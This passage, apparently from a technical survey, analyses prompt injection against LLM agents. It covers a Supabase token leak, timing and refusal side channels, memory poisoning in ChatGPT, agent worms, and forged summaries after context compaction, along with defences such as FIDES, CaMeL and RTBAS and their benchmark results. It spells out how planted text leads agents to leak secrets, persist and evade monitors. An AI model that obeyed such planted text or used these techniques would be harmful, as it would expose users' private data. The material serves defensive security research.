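Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that such an attack is possible, but reports no known case of a customer losing data this way. It also denies that the MCP server bypasses row-level security, whereas General Analysis had written that the agent's database role does. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because row-level security stopped the customer from opening the token table but did not restrict the agent's more powerful key.

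One remedy leaves the customer able to write to the agent but not read from it. Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which runs the agent's queries as a database user who can't change anything and disables the other tools that make changes. The customer can still read and write the ticket, so their direct scope is unchanged, but the agent can no longer put the tokens there. As Willison points out, this removes the attacker's way of getting data out.

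Read-only mode blocks only that route, though. Supabase warns that planted text can still make an agent in this mode output private data. If Cursor also has a tool that sends web requests, the customer may be able to receive the tokens through it. A tester therefore has to check all of the agent's tools to find out whether an attacker who plants text can also see any of the results.

### Three observers of the same agent

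Attackers can also learn from what an agent does with data they can't read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* defines three observers of an agent whose tool calls all pass through a runtime monitor:

- The event-level observer sees the contents and order of the messages they receive.
- The step-level observer also sees when each step happens, as someone who timed the replies would.
- The observer with views may also see which requests the monitor refuses, for example through an error message or a public log, and which source the agent reads from.

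The paper's Call Approval example separates the first two. An agent reads a stranger's email, the owner approves a reply, and the agent sends it. Each approval allows one message with exactly the approved text. The agent also has a private value in memory, which it never sends as part of the task. The email contains an instruction to send this value, and the model follows it just after the owner approves the reply.

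Suppose the private value is the day the owner leaves on holiday, and the approved reply is "Friday". The table compares two runs:

| Step | Owner leaves on Monday | Owner leaves on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the stranger's email | Agent reads the stranger's email |
| 2 | Owner approves "Friday" | Owner approves "Friday" |
| 3 | Model tries to send "Monday"; monitor refuses | Model tries to send "Friday"; monitor allows it |
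| 4 | Agent sends the planned reply, "Friday" | Agent tries to send the planned reply; monitor refuses because the approval is used up |

In both runs, the stranger receives a single message, "Friday", so an event-level observer can't tell the runs apart. A step-level observer sees that the message came one step earlier in the second run, and learns that the owner leaves on Friday. In practice, step times vary, so the stranger might need many runs to notice the difference. Each run also tests only one guess, whether the private value equals the approved reply, so this method could reveal a day of the week quickly but would be impractical for finding an account number.

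In Permission Probe, the stranger can learn a private setting from refusals but not from timing. The owner's setting decides whether the agent may use an internal logging tool. The task is only to show the owner an email, which requires no tool calls. In the email, the stranger tells the model to call the logging tool anyway. The monitor allows the call if the setting is on and refuses it if the setting is off. The stranger can't see the tool or its log, so neither of the first two observers learns anything. But a stranger who can see error messages that name the refused tool learns that the setting is off if an error appears and on if none does. An error message that repeated the whole request could reveal much more, because the request's arguments might contain secrets.

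Dongol, the paper's author, warns that the first two observers don't form a nested series, although they look like one. Their definitions also limit which runs can be compared. At the event level, two runs are compared only if the same number of messages reaches the attacker between consecutive reads of untrusted content. At the step level, they must take the same number of steps and read untrusted content at the same steps. Suppose the agent needs one more internal step when a secret bit is 1 than when it is 0, and a planted instruction makes it send that bit to the attacker. The event level detects this leak, but the step level doesn't compare the two runs because they differ in length. A real attacker with a clock would see both the message and the delay. The confidentiality requirement used earlier avoids this problem because it compares all runs with the same attacker input and different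 secrets.

### Refusals that the agent passes on

An attacker can sometimes learn from a refusal without seeing any error message. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that reads text planted by an attacker and tries to open a protected file. The monitor refuses with "permission denied" rather than "file not found", which gives the agent evidence that the file exists. The planted text includes an instruction to email this fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so a monitor that tracks only the data returned by successful calls cannot link the email to the refused call.

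A single refusal may reveal little, but an attacker can combine many. If the agent tries 20 files and reports which ones exist, the attacker learns up to 20 bits. The agent could also use a calculator tool to encode the answers as a number before sending them, which would further hide their connection to the files.

Chinaei built a monitor that records each refused call and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a test, the monitor blocked all three attacks, while a simpler monitor that tracked only returned data missed all three. Checking a call took less than a millisecond. But only one of the three attacks involved a refusal, so the test shows that the method can work but not how reliably. Marking only the next call would, by itself, miss an agent that made one unrelated call before reporting what it had learned from the refusal. Marking every later call would catch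 more leaks but would also mark harmless calls that follow a refusal.

A two-run comparison, with the file present in one run and absent in the other, detects the leak without tracing its path.

### Private questions revealed by web requests

An agent that researches a question on the web reveals information about that question through the pages it chooses to open. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used these choices to reconstruct what users had asked. Their attacker runs a website and can add one link to a page that the agent visits. The attacker doesn't know the user's question and sees only the requests that reach the attacker's own site, including their order and timing.

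In one example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent follows the attacker's link and finds two references, one on clinical outcomes and one on biological mechanisms. It opens the one on mechanisms, which offers a further choice between immune response and pathogenesis, and then chooses immune response. The attacker now knows that the agent is researching the immune response, although the agent has sent no private text. A choice among k pages can reveal up to log₂ k bits, so a choice among four can reveal up to two bits.

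Liang and colleagues compared six signals in a test where the attacker had to identify which of four topics the agent wanted, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The agent's choice of page revealed the correct topic in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. Timing did so in only 58.6%, which suggests that a leak like the one in Call Approval would be usable but noisy. The amount of data transferred revealed the correct topic in 62.4% of trials with a signal, but only 41.5% of trials produced one.

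They then ran the full attack, called SNOOP, against four agents with three models, using 500 StackExchange questions and 378 dialogue turns representing 26 invented users. They scored the reconstructions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the attacker misses true items or adds false ones. The average was 0.89 for the concepts in a question and 0.80 for a user's profile, with about six probes per question.

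Four existing defences changed these scores by less than 0.03. One of them was FIDES, whose guarantee excludes implicit flows such as this one, where the user's question affects only the choice of page. Liang and colleagues proposed that the agent download a fixed number of pages without using the private context, then choose among the local copies. This cut both scores to 0.39. How much of the remaining 0.39 is leakage depends on what an attacker would score by guessing without seeing any requests.

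### Extending the pair (R, W)

Splitting a component, as with the support tickets, is the simplest way to describe partial access. Each additional component multiplies the number of possible scopes by four. Making each of 1,000 tickets a separate component would give at least 4¹⁰⁰⁰ scopes, but a test with one customer as the attacker needs the tickets split into only two parts. Splitting can't express a rule such as "may add messages but not delete them", because this rule restricts how the attacker can change a component rather than which parts they can change.

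For such rules, a tester can replace W with a set of allowed edits for each component. Let E_c contain the pair (x, x′) if the attacker may change the contents of component c from x to x′. E_c contains only the pairs (x, x) if the attacker has no write access, and every pair if the attacker has full write access. If the attacker may only append text, x′ must begin with x. A limit of 200 characters also requires x′ to be at most 200 characters longer than the original contents. The limit must apply to the total added across all edits, because an attacker could otherwise add text of any length by appending 200 characters repeatedly.

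One attacker can write at least as much as another if, for every component, the first attacker's allowed edits include all of the second's. If both have the same reading rights, the proof about the best possible attackers still holds, because the first can copy anything the second does. But partial writers are often incomparable. For example, one may only be able to add a long message at the end of a ticket, while another can only change its subject line.

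The notation grows quickly. A component with three possible contents is either in W or not, but it has 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of allowed edits, because each of the six changes from one value to another can be allowed or forbidden. But strict limits on writing make tests more conclusive. If the attacker can only set a ticket's priority to low, medium or high, three runs of a deterministic agent cover all of the attacker's choices, as long as the request and all other contents stay the same. If the attacker can write 200 characters of free text from a 50-character alphabet, there are about 10³⁴⁰ possible messages.

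Modelling side observations requires replacing R with a function, obs, that returns everything the attacker sees of a run. For an ordinary reader, obs returns the contents of the components in R. For a step-level observer it also returns times, and for the stranger in Permission Probe it returns the name of each refused tool. One observer sees at least as much as another if the first can work out the second's view from their own. The confidentiality requirement O(a, s) = O(a, s′) stays the same, because O already stood for everything the attacker observes.

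Observation functions are even harder to list than scopes. Four possible runs already allow 15 observers, each defined by which runs look alike to it. A very detailed function can also make the requirement impossible to meet. If obs includes arrival times to the millisecond, ordinary network delays will make almost any two runs differ, whether or not there is a leak. The tester then has to compare the distributions of arrival times over many runs, or round the times and state that the result doesn't cover differences too small to survive rounding.

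Most readers can check a short list of components much more easily than a set of functions and allowed edits, so a tester can keep the pair (R, W) as the basic description and add detail only where it changes what the attacker can do. For the Supabase customer, the tester would split the message table and state that the customer may only add messages to their own ticket. Arrival times would add little, because the tokens come back in plain text.

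## Access that spreads through memory, files and other agents

The Supabase customer could open only their own ticket, but received private tokens because the agent copied them into it. The tokens were outside the customer's starting scope, the pair (R, W) that a tester writes down, but inside their effective scope. Noninterference defines the effective scope exactly, but checking it would require testing every possible input. A short graph calculation gives an upper bound instead.

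### Following the edges

Draw a node for each component, and an edge from X to Y if the agent may copy text from X into Y or may let what it read in X affect what it puts in Y. To find what the attacker may be able to alter, start with W and add every component that has an edge from a component already in the set. Repeat until a round adds nothing:

W₀ = W, and Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ {Y : X → Y for some X in Wₖ}.

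The result, W*, is the smallest set that contains W and has no edge leading out of it. Every round except the last adds at least one component, so six components need at most six rounds.

Suppose the mail assistant has a precaution. Its runtime monitor refuses to send mail in any session in which the assistant has opened the inbox. The edges are then:

| After reading | The agent may write to |
|---|---|
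| Inbox | Memory notes |
| Memory notes | Memory notes, outgoing mail |
| System prompt, user request or tool descriptions | Memory notes, outgoing mail |

The stranger starts with W = {inbox}. Round one adds the memory notes, because the assistant may save something from a message. Round two adds the outgoing mail, because a later session may open the notes without opening the inbox. Round three adds nothing.

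On Monday, for example, the owner asks for a summary of the mail, and the assistant saves a "new address for the plumber" from the stranger's message. On Thursday, the owner asks the assistant to confirm the plumber's appointment, and it sends the confirmation to the stranger, even though the monitor enforced its rule in both sessions.

The calculation for reading follows the edges backwards. It starts with R = {outgoing mail} and, in each round, adds every component that has an edge into R. The first round adds the system prompt, the user request, the tool descriptions and the memory notes. The second adds the inbox, which has an edge to the notes. The stranger may be able to learn something from all six components, including the account number.

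Other agents extend the graph. If a colleague also has a mail assistant, the outgoing mail has an edge to that assistant's inbox, and from there to everything it can write. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested such chains in three open-source agent frameworks. A worm here is planted text that makes each agent pass it on. From a single message, the text spread through three agents within each framework, and through three agents across different frameworks, without further human action. In another test, an agent that could only handle files and send messages passed planted text to one that could run commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions.

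Zha and Wang also switched off permissions in one framework. Switching off messaging stopped the text from spreading but left it in the agent's files, while switching off file writing stopped it from persisting but not from spreading. Both permissions had to be off to prevent both effects. This matches the graph, where each permission supplies different edges. They leave detailed measurements to a later version of the paper, so these tests show that spread is possible but not how common it would be.

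### Possible influence and actual influence

The calculation gives an upper bound because an edge only means that influence may occur. The model may ignore the stranger's message, or save a summary that omits the planted part. The graph treats an edge that can carry only a yes or no the same as one that can carry a whole file. It also does not record the order of events. If the assistant sends its last mail before it first reads the stranger's message, that message cannot influence any mail sent in that run, but the graph still contains the path.

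The bound holds only if the graph has an edge for every information flow. It needs an edge where a refusal reveals whether a file exists, or where the agent's choice of web page reveals the user's question. A tester who draws edges only for copied text will get a set that is too small.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after a run and tries to detect which possible influences actually occurred. It marks text from untrusted sources, stores the marks alongside saved memories, and restores them when a later session loads those memories. For each consequential tool call, NeuroTaint looks for a source's wording or meaning in the arguments. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text.

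The test had 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks, with 200 of the scenarios designed so that an untrusted source influences a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.928. The comparison method, based on FIDES, mostly treats a path from source to call as evidence of influence. It detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522. It wrongly flagged more than half of the scenarios without influence, which shows how much a path alone can overcount.

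The path method missed 92 calls, which is more surprising because a true upper bound would miss none. It flagged no calls in four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses. It also lost track of sources when a session ended. A path method therefore gives an upper bound only where its graph is complete, and can undercount elsewhere.

One weakness of NeuroTaint is that it uses a language model to predict what the agent would have done without the source, whereas a two-run comparison would run the agent again to find out. The benchmark's labels also record what each scenario was designed to cause, which may not happen. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before the sensitive call. If so, the actual influence shrank even though the possible paths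 stayed the same.

### Opaque and exposed reads

A tester can tighten the bound by checking what the model receives when the agent uses a file. Zha and Wang distinguish two kinds of read:

- In an exposed read, the file's contents, or a free-text version of them, enter the model's context or another part of the system that decides what to do.
- In an opaque read, trusted code examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or "valid".

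They count every exposed read as influence, regardless of what the model does with what it reads, because whether the text materially changes a later decision is "undecidable in general".

Suppose the mail assistant can no longer open its memory notes, and trusted code instead compares the address on a draft with the address in the notes and returns "match" or "no match". If we treat this as an opaque read, the edge from the notes to the outgoing mail disappears. The stranger can still affect the notes but not the outgoing mail, so W* is {inbox, memory notes}. Running the calculation backwards from the outgoing mail no longer reaches the notes or the inbox, which removes the account number from the stranger's effective scope. However, the assistant also can't check the owner's week before answering the plumber.

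Deleting the edge is a slight simplification, because an answer of "match" or "no match" still carries one bit. A stranger who can change the address in the notes can choose which answer the code gives. If code answers yes or no to guesses about a secret, repeated calls can reveal all of it, as with the bank balance. Zha and Wang also allow opaque reads to return hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. That is reasonable for their purpose of keeping planted text away from the model, but anyone can recover a four-digit PIN from its plain hash by trying all 10,000 possibilities. A tester should delete an edge only if every possible answer is harmless, and otherwise keep it and record how much information it can carry.

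### How often stored text takes effect

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, measured separate steps along such a path. Their benchmark has 310 cases, each with three stages:

1. In the write stage, malicious content reaches the agent during an ordinary task. The test checks whether its meaning remains in memory.
2. In the execute stage, a new session begins with a harmless request. The test checks whether the agent recalls the content, adopts it and causes a specified effect outside the agent, such as sending data to a simulated service.
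3. In the forget stage, which starts from a separate copy of the same poisoned memory, the user asks for a clean-up. The test checks whether the malicious content is gone and the useful memories are intact.

In one example, a supplier's document gives payment details valid until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the date, so it treats them as permanent and misdirects a payment in July.

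Chen and colleagues ran all the cases on 24 configurations, combining two agent harnesses, four memory systems and three models. On average, the malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the whole chain from writing to outside effect succeeded in 50.3%. The largest drop came between recall and adoption, from 76.1% to 53.7%. The clean-up removed the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but did so without losing useful memories in only 56.1%.

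The whole chain succeeded in 33.9% to 64.5% of cases, depending on the configuration, and no memory system was always safer than the others. The averages also combine cases with different starting scopes. In some, the content arrives in a file, and in others someone types it directly to the agent, so 84.2% does not estimate the rate for a stranger who can only send mail. Each case ran once per configuration, and a language model judged most of the steps, agreeing with human annotators on about 91% of a sample.

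Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared delayed attacks with immediate ones. They built 1,896 test instances from 474 base cases, running each case once as an attack within a single request and once for each of three places where content can persist: the conversation history, memory, and reusable skills (saved instructions for a type of task). These are the average success rates across seven models:

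| Planted content | Same request | Later, from conversation | Later, from memory | Later, from skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for missing details, then misuse them | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Models that better resisted immediate attacks did not always better resist delayed ones. With a planted instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed less often than DeepSeek-R1 within one request (6.2% against 17.9%) but far more often when the instruction came back later as a skill (92.6% against 57.4%). Part of the gap between these conditions may come from wording, because Li and colleagues used a different attack template for each type of storage. These tests also used tools simulated by a language model, but in a smaller test with working file, database and web tools, delayed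 attacks still succeeded about 40% of the time on both models tested.

### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published by Embrace The Red in September 2024, is an early demonstration on a widely used product. A web page or document could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded that instruction, and the macOS app then sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server. An attacker with write access to one page could therefore read every later conversation.

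The researcher had reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories, but OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. After a June report showed continuing data theft, OpenAI released a fix in September. The fix blocked the image requests that carried data out, which removed an edge in the graph that let the attacker read, but it left the edge that let the attacker write to memory through a web page.

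According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail. ChatGPT could still use memory first and connectors afterwards, however, and a shared file could still change its memory. Radware reported that this again allowed lasting data theft, and OpenAI fixed the problem in December 2025.

OpenAI released its optional Lockdown Mode more widely in June 2026 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes it as a way to limit outgoing requests, for example by restricting web browsing to cached pages. The mode leaves memory unchanged and doesn't stop injected text from affecting answers. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that OpenAI had patched a way around it.

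Blocking outgoing data doesn't stop attackers who only want to change what an assistant recommends. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports many real attempts to do this using links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt is an instruction to remember a company as the best choice. Such an attacker controls one user request and doesn't need to read anything, so R can be empty.

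### Tests that reset the agent

Benchmarks often restore the agent to a clean state after each task so that one task can't affect the next. The reset also deletes anything the attacker has planted. In the Monday and Thursday example, a test that clears the notes on Monday evening would record a failed attack, because the stranger had received nothing by then.

A path that passes through stored notes once needs at least two sessions, and a path that passes through two stores, each read only in a later session, needs three. A test with fewer sessions can't detect the effect, even if it is repeated many times. Clearing only the conversation also isn't enough to protect a real user. Li and colleagues gave attacks that had been saved but had not yet worked another chance to work in a new session. For instructions stored in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, the share that had succeeded rose from 41.0%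 to 85.6%.

Testers can keep results independent by resetting between sequences of sessions instead of between individual sessions. Each sequence starts from a clean copy and keeps its memory until the end. MemSecBench similarly starts its execute and forget stages from separate copies of the same poisoned state, so neither stage can affect the other.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

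Long sessions can also lose the record of where text came from. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, many agent harnesses replace earlier turns with a model-written summary, a process called context compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message.

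For the mail assistant, compaction would add an edge from the inbox to the user request, because the stranger's message goes into a summary that appears where the owner's words belong. The user request would then be in W*, the set of components the stranger may be able to alter, although the earlier calculation left it out.

Fei and colleagues tested how compaction affects Progent, a program that uses the user's request to decide which actions to allow. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, and an attacker's notice, presented as ordinary data, gave a different account. After compaction, Progent's rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the rules and 59% when another did. Rules based on the user's own words never allowed it. These figures count permissions, not completed payments.

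A better summary can't fully solve this. Fei and colleagues prove that if a check sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it, then

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ d,

where the left side compares how often the check accepts a genuine record and a forged one, and d is the statistical distance between the texts it sees in the two cases. If d is 0.1 and the check accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgery is a perfect imitation, d is zero and the check accepts both equally often. Their remedy is to authenticate the user's messages on arrival and pass them to Progent word for word, while the agent continues from the summary. In 40 attacked runs with this change, no attacker's action succeeded. It doesn't help when the user leaves the choice of payee to a document, because the user's words then don't contain the answer.

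Saved memories can lose their origin in the same way. An agent may read on a web page that a product "has been approved" and, weeks later, treat that statement as its owner's own decision. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each saved claim the lowest authority of any text in the model's context when it extracted the claim, unless the user explicitly asks to keep the claim. This method applies Denning's rule for combined data to trust.

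### Whether the starting scope still matters

The stranger, the supplier and the malicious user have different reading rights, but all three can read the outgoing mail, so the backward calculation gives each of them all six components. The starting scopes may therefore seem pointless, and a tester could skip them and assume that every attacker can read everything.

The starting scope is an assumption about the attacker, and the effective scope is a finding about a particular system under that assumption. The stranger has the same starting scope against the original mail assistant and the version with opaque notes, but may receive the account number from the original and at most a "match" or "no match" from the other. If the tester gave the stranger direct access to the notes in both, the two designs would look equally insecure.

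Starting with the effective scope would also make attacks too easy. An attacker with direct write access can put any text in the notes, but a stranger whose message reaches them through the assistant depends on what the assistant saves and in what words. In MemSecBench, the whole chain succeeded in 50.3% of all cases, but in 59.6% of the cases where the malicious content had been stored.

A tester may still have good reason to start with poisoned notes, for example to study recall without waiting for a successful write. The notes then belong in the starting W, and the success rate applies to an attacker who has already altered them.

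## Prompt injection as a violation of integrity

When the stranger gets a false address into the mail assistant's notes and later receives the plumber's confirmation, the attack ends in a leak. But it works because a stranger's text decided where a mail went. If that is the essential failure, prompt injection violates integrity whatever the attacker gains from it, and a defence should limit what untrusted text can influence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

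1. Every input has a known source, and every source has a known level of trust.
2. A model that has read untrusted text becomes untrusted itself.
3. The harm in prompt injection is untrusted influence on a consequential action, meaning a tool call with effects that matter, such as sending mail, paying or deleting.
4. Refusing consequential actions while the model is untrusted therefore prevents the harm.

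Each step has a counterpart in Biba's low-water-mark policy:

| Step | Biba's policy | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every object has an integrity level | The owner's request is trusted and incoming mail is untrusted |
| 2 | A process sinks to the level of the least trusted object it has read | After opening the stranger's mail, the assistant is as untrusted as the stranger |
| 3 | Damage occurs when information reaches an object more trusted than its source | The stranger's text determines whom the assistant writes to |
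| 4 | A process can't write to objects more trusted than itself | The runtime monitor refuses to send, pay or delete |

If the assistant takes no consequential action after opening the stranger's mail, its consequential actions can't depend on the mail's contents. It therefore meets the integrity requirement T(a, s) = T(a′, s). The argument is valid, so any serious objection has to dispute a premise.

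The argument also doesn't depend on whether the injection succeeds, because a model that reads an injection gets the same label whether it follows or ignores it. The defence therefore protects models that are susceptible to injection as well as it protects resistant ones, but it doesn't relax its restrictions for the resistant ones.

### Three attacks under two rules

Suppose the stranger sends one of three emails. The first contains an instruction to delete the plumber's messages. The second contains an instruction to open a URL on the stranger's website that ends in the owner's account number. The third contains no instruction, only a false claim that the plumber has gone out of business, which the assistant repeats in a summary.

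| Attack | Secrecy rule: secrets go only to permitted readers | Integrity rule: no consequential action after reading untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Misses it | Stops it |
| Web request with the account number | Stops it | Stops it if opening a page counts as consequential |
| False fact in a summary | Misses it | Misses it |

The deletion shows most clearly why an integrity policy is needed. It leaks no secret, so a secrecy lattice cannot rule it out, however fine-grained its labels are.

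The web request is less clear because opening a page looks like reading. An integrity rule that covers only sending, paying and deleting would allow the request, and the account number would appear in the stranger's server log. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests a secrecy rule that lets read-only tools with access to the open web run unattended only if all their arguments are public.

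Some leaks involve no injection, so an integrity rule designed only to detect attackers would miss them. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has emailed Alex to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco on its own.

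Secrecy labels have the opposite weakness, because they can't distinguish a release the owner wants from one a stranger has arranged. Microsoft revisits the attack in which a public GitHub issue made an agent publish data from private repositories. An integrity rule alone would stop the agent from replying to any stranger's issue, and a secrecy rule alone would stop the owner from ever publishing private work through the agent. Microsoft's proposed policy blocks a public post only when the agent has read both untrusted and private content, so the agent can still work on its own when it uses only public or only private repositories.

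This combination still depends on the labels. Microsoft also publishes a policy for a messaging tool that allows any message written in a trusted context, even if some recipients aren't permitted readers. That policy would block Alex's reply to Marco only because incoming mail is labelled untrusted. If the company labelled colleagues' mail as trusted, the policy would allow the sales figures to be sent.

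### How FIDES keeps the model trusted

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues whose secrecy guarantee came up earlier, turns the argument into working software. It gives every message, tool result and tool argument a pair of labels: trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. Code outside the model checks each tool call against two policies. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them trusted action and permitted flow:

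- Trusted action allows a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. The policy can require trusted arguments too.
- Permitted flow allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data.

A tool that sends data can require both policies or either one. If either is enough, data can reach someone outside its reader set only when no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it, a property called robust declassification. Permitted flow alone limits what a prompt injection can reveal but doesn't prevent the injection.

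With these checks alone, one newsletter would still lock the mail assistant out, as under Biba's policy. FIDES avoids this by keeping incoming mail out of the model's sight. When a tool returns something less trusted or more secret than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose the owner wants the three latest mails sent to them as a chat message:

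1. The model calls the tool that reads mail and gets back variable names in place of the text.
2. It calls the messaging tool with the owner as the recipient and those names as the message.
3. FIDES fills in the text and checks the labels. The text is untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted.

If the owner wants a summary instead, a model has to read the mails. FIDES uses a second, "quarantined" model without tools for this and stores its output in another variable. A planted instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't change where the summary is sent.

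Other tasks require the main model to get information from the mail. If the owner says "add a meeting to my calendar if anyone has asked for one", the main model needs to check whether anyone has. The quarantined model can answer this in a format that allows only yes or no. FIDES can record in the label that the answer carries one bit, and a policy may allow an untrusted bit where it would block untrusted text. The main model can also open the variable and read everything, but its context then becomes untrusted and the trusted-action policy blocks the actions that follow.

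Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### Noninterference for trust, explicit secrecy for secrets

FIDES provides noninterference for integrity when its trusted-action policy covers a tool call's arguments as well as the decision to make the call. If two runs differ only in untrusted text, the model receives the same input and takes the same actions in both until it opens that text. After that, the policy blocks every consequential action in both runs. The guarantee weakens if the policy accepts an untrusted yes-or-no value or if a person approves a blocked call.

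The guarantee for confidentiality is only explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that if two stores d₁ and d₂ differ only in their secrets, g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to the attacker. It puts no condition on which steps the agent takes, so a secret may determine g.

Suppose two public web pages are stored in variables, and the assistant then reads the owner's diary. It sends the plumber one page if the owner will be home on Friday and the other if not. Permitted flow allows both messages, because anyone may read either page. But a plumber who knows how the assistant chooses still learns whether the owner will be home.

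Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for secrets, since an agent that had read a secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects. Yet trusted action imposes a similar restriction for integrity, because an agent that has read untrusted text can't take consequential actions. There is a reasonable case for treating secrecy and integrity differently when an attacker gets only one run, because a single wrong branch can make the assistant delete the inbox but reveals little of a secret.

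### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. The main tests used GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, so the checks provided the security and the variables mainly preserved usefulness. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

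| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks hurt performance most in banking and Slack because more than 40% of those tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. FIDES had no advantage in travel because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they leak no secrets, so the checks did not hurt the ordinary agent's performance there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle variables better.

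The zero means that no attack forbidden by the policies succeeded, which is what the design is meant to guarantee. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded a few successful attacks even with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. The policy had in fact blocked some of these calls. Others succeeded through actions the policy permitted, such as Slack messages without links, or changed only the text of an answer.

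### CaMeL and RTBAS

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is stricter because the model that writes the plan as a program sees only the user's request, not the untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy before each tool call.

In an example from Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), the policy allows a calendar invitation only if every participant may read the event's details or all participants come directly from the user. If an injection substitutes the attacker's address for a participant's, the interpreter blocks the invitation. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and successful attacks fell to zero for most models and task groups. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks.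 *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than limiting the agent's tools, marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after that text.

As Kolluri and colleagues point out, this protection means that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL can forward an email or extract an address from it, but it can't carry out a to-do list if it has to open the email to learn what the items are.

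Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, instead let the main model read untrusted text when it seems to need it. Before each response, their software takes four steps:

1. A screener picks out the passages of the conversation that matter for the next step.
2. The software joins the labels of those passages.
3. It blanks out every passage that is more secret or less trusted than the joined label allows.
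4. The model responds to what remains, and the software checks any tool call against the joined label. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the user has to confirm it.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners: a language model that judges relevance, and a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output draws on each part of its input. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, both screeners stopped every policy-violating attack across 629 pairings of AgentDojo tasks and attacks. The language-model screener reduced task completion by less than 1% under attack and by 10% without attacks. The neural network reduced it by 3% under attack and by 7.4% without attacks.

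On Slack, task completion without attacks dropped to 22% with the language model and 33% with the network, because many of those tasks act on untrusted web pages. The tests blocked disallowed calls without asking a user to confirm them, so more tasks would have been completed if a user had approved the harmless calls. The results may slightly overstate the network's performance, since Zhong and colleagues trained it on 40 cases from the same benchmark.

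### Inputs with the wrong label

The first premise fails whenever a label doesn't match where the text came from. If the owner copies the stranger's mail into a request and asks what it means, the assistant receives the stranger's instructions labelled with the owner's level of trust. Zhong and colleagues found a similar case in one office task, where text labelled as the user's own contained a possible injection that their system didn't track. Software can also mislabel text on its own, as when a coding agent inserts a summary of earlier text as a user message.

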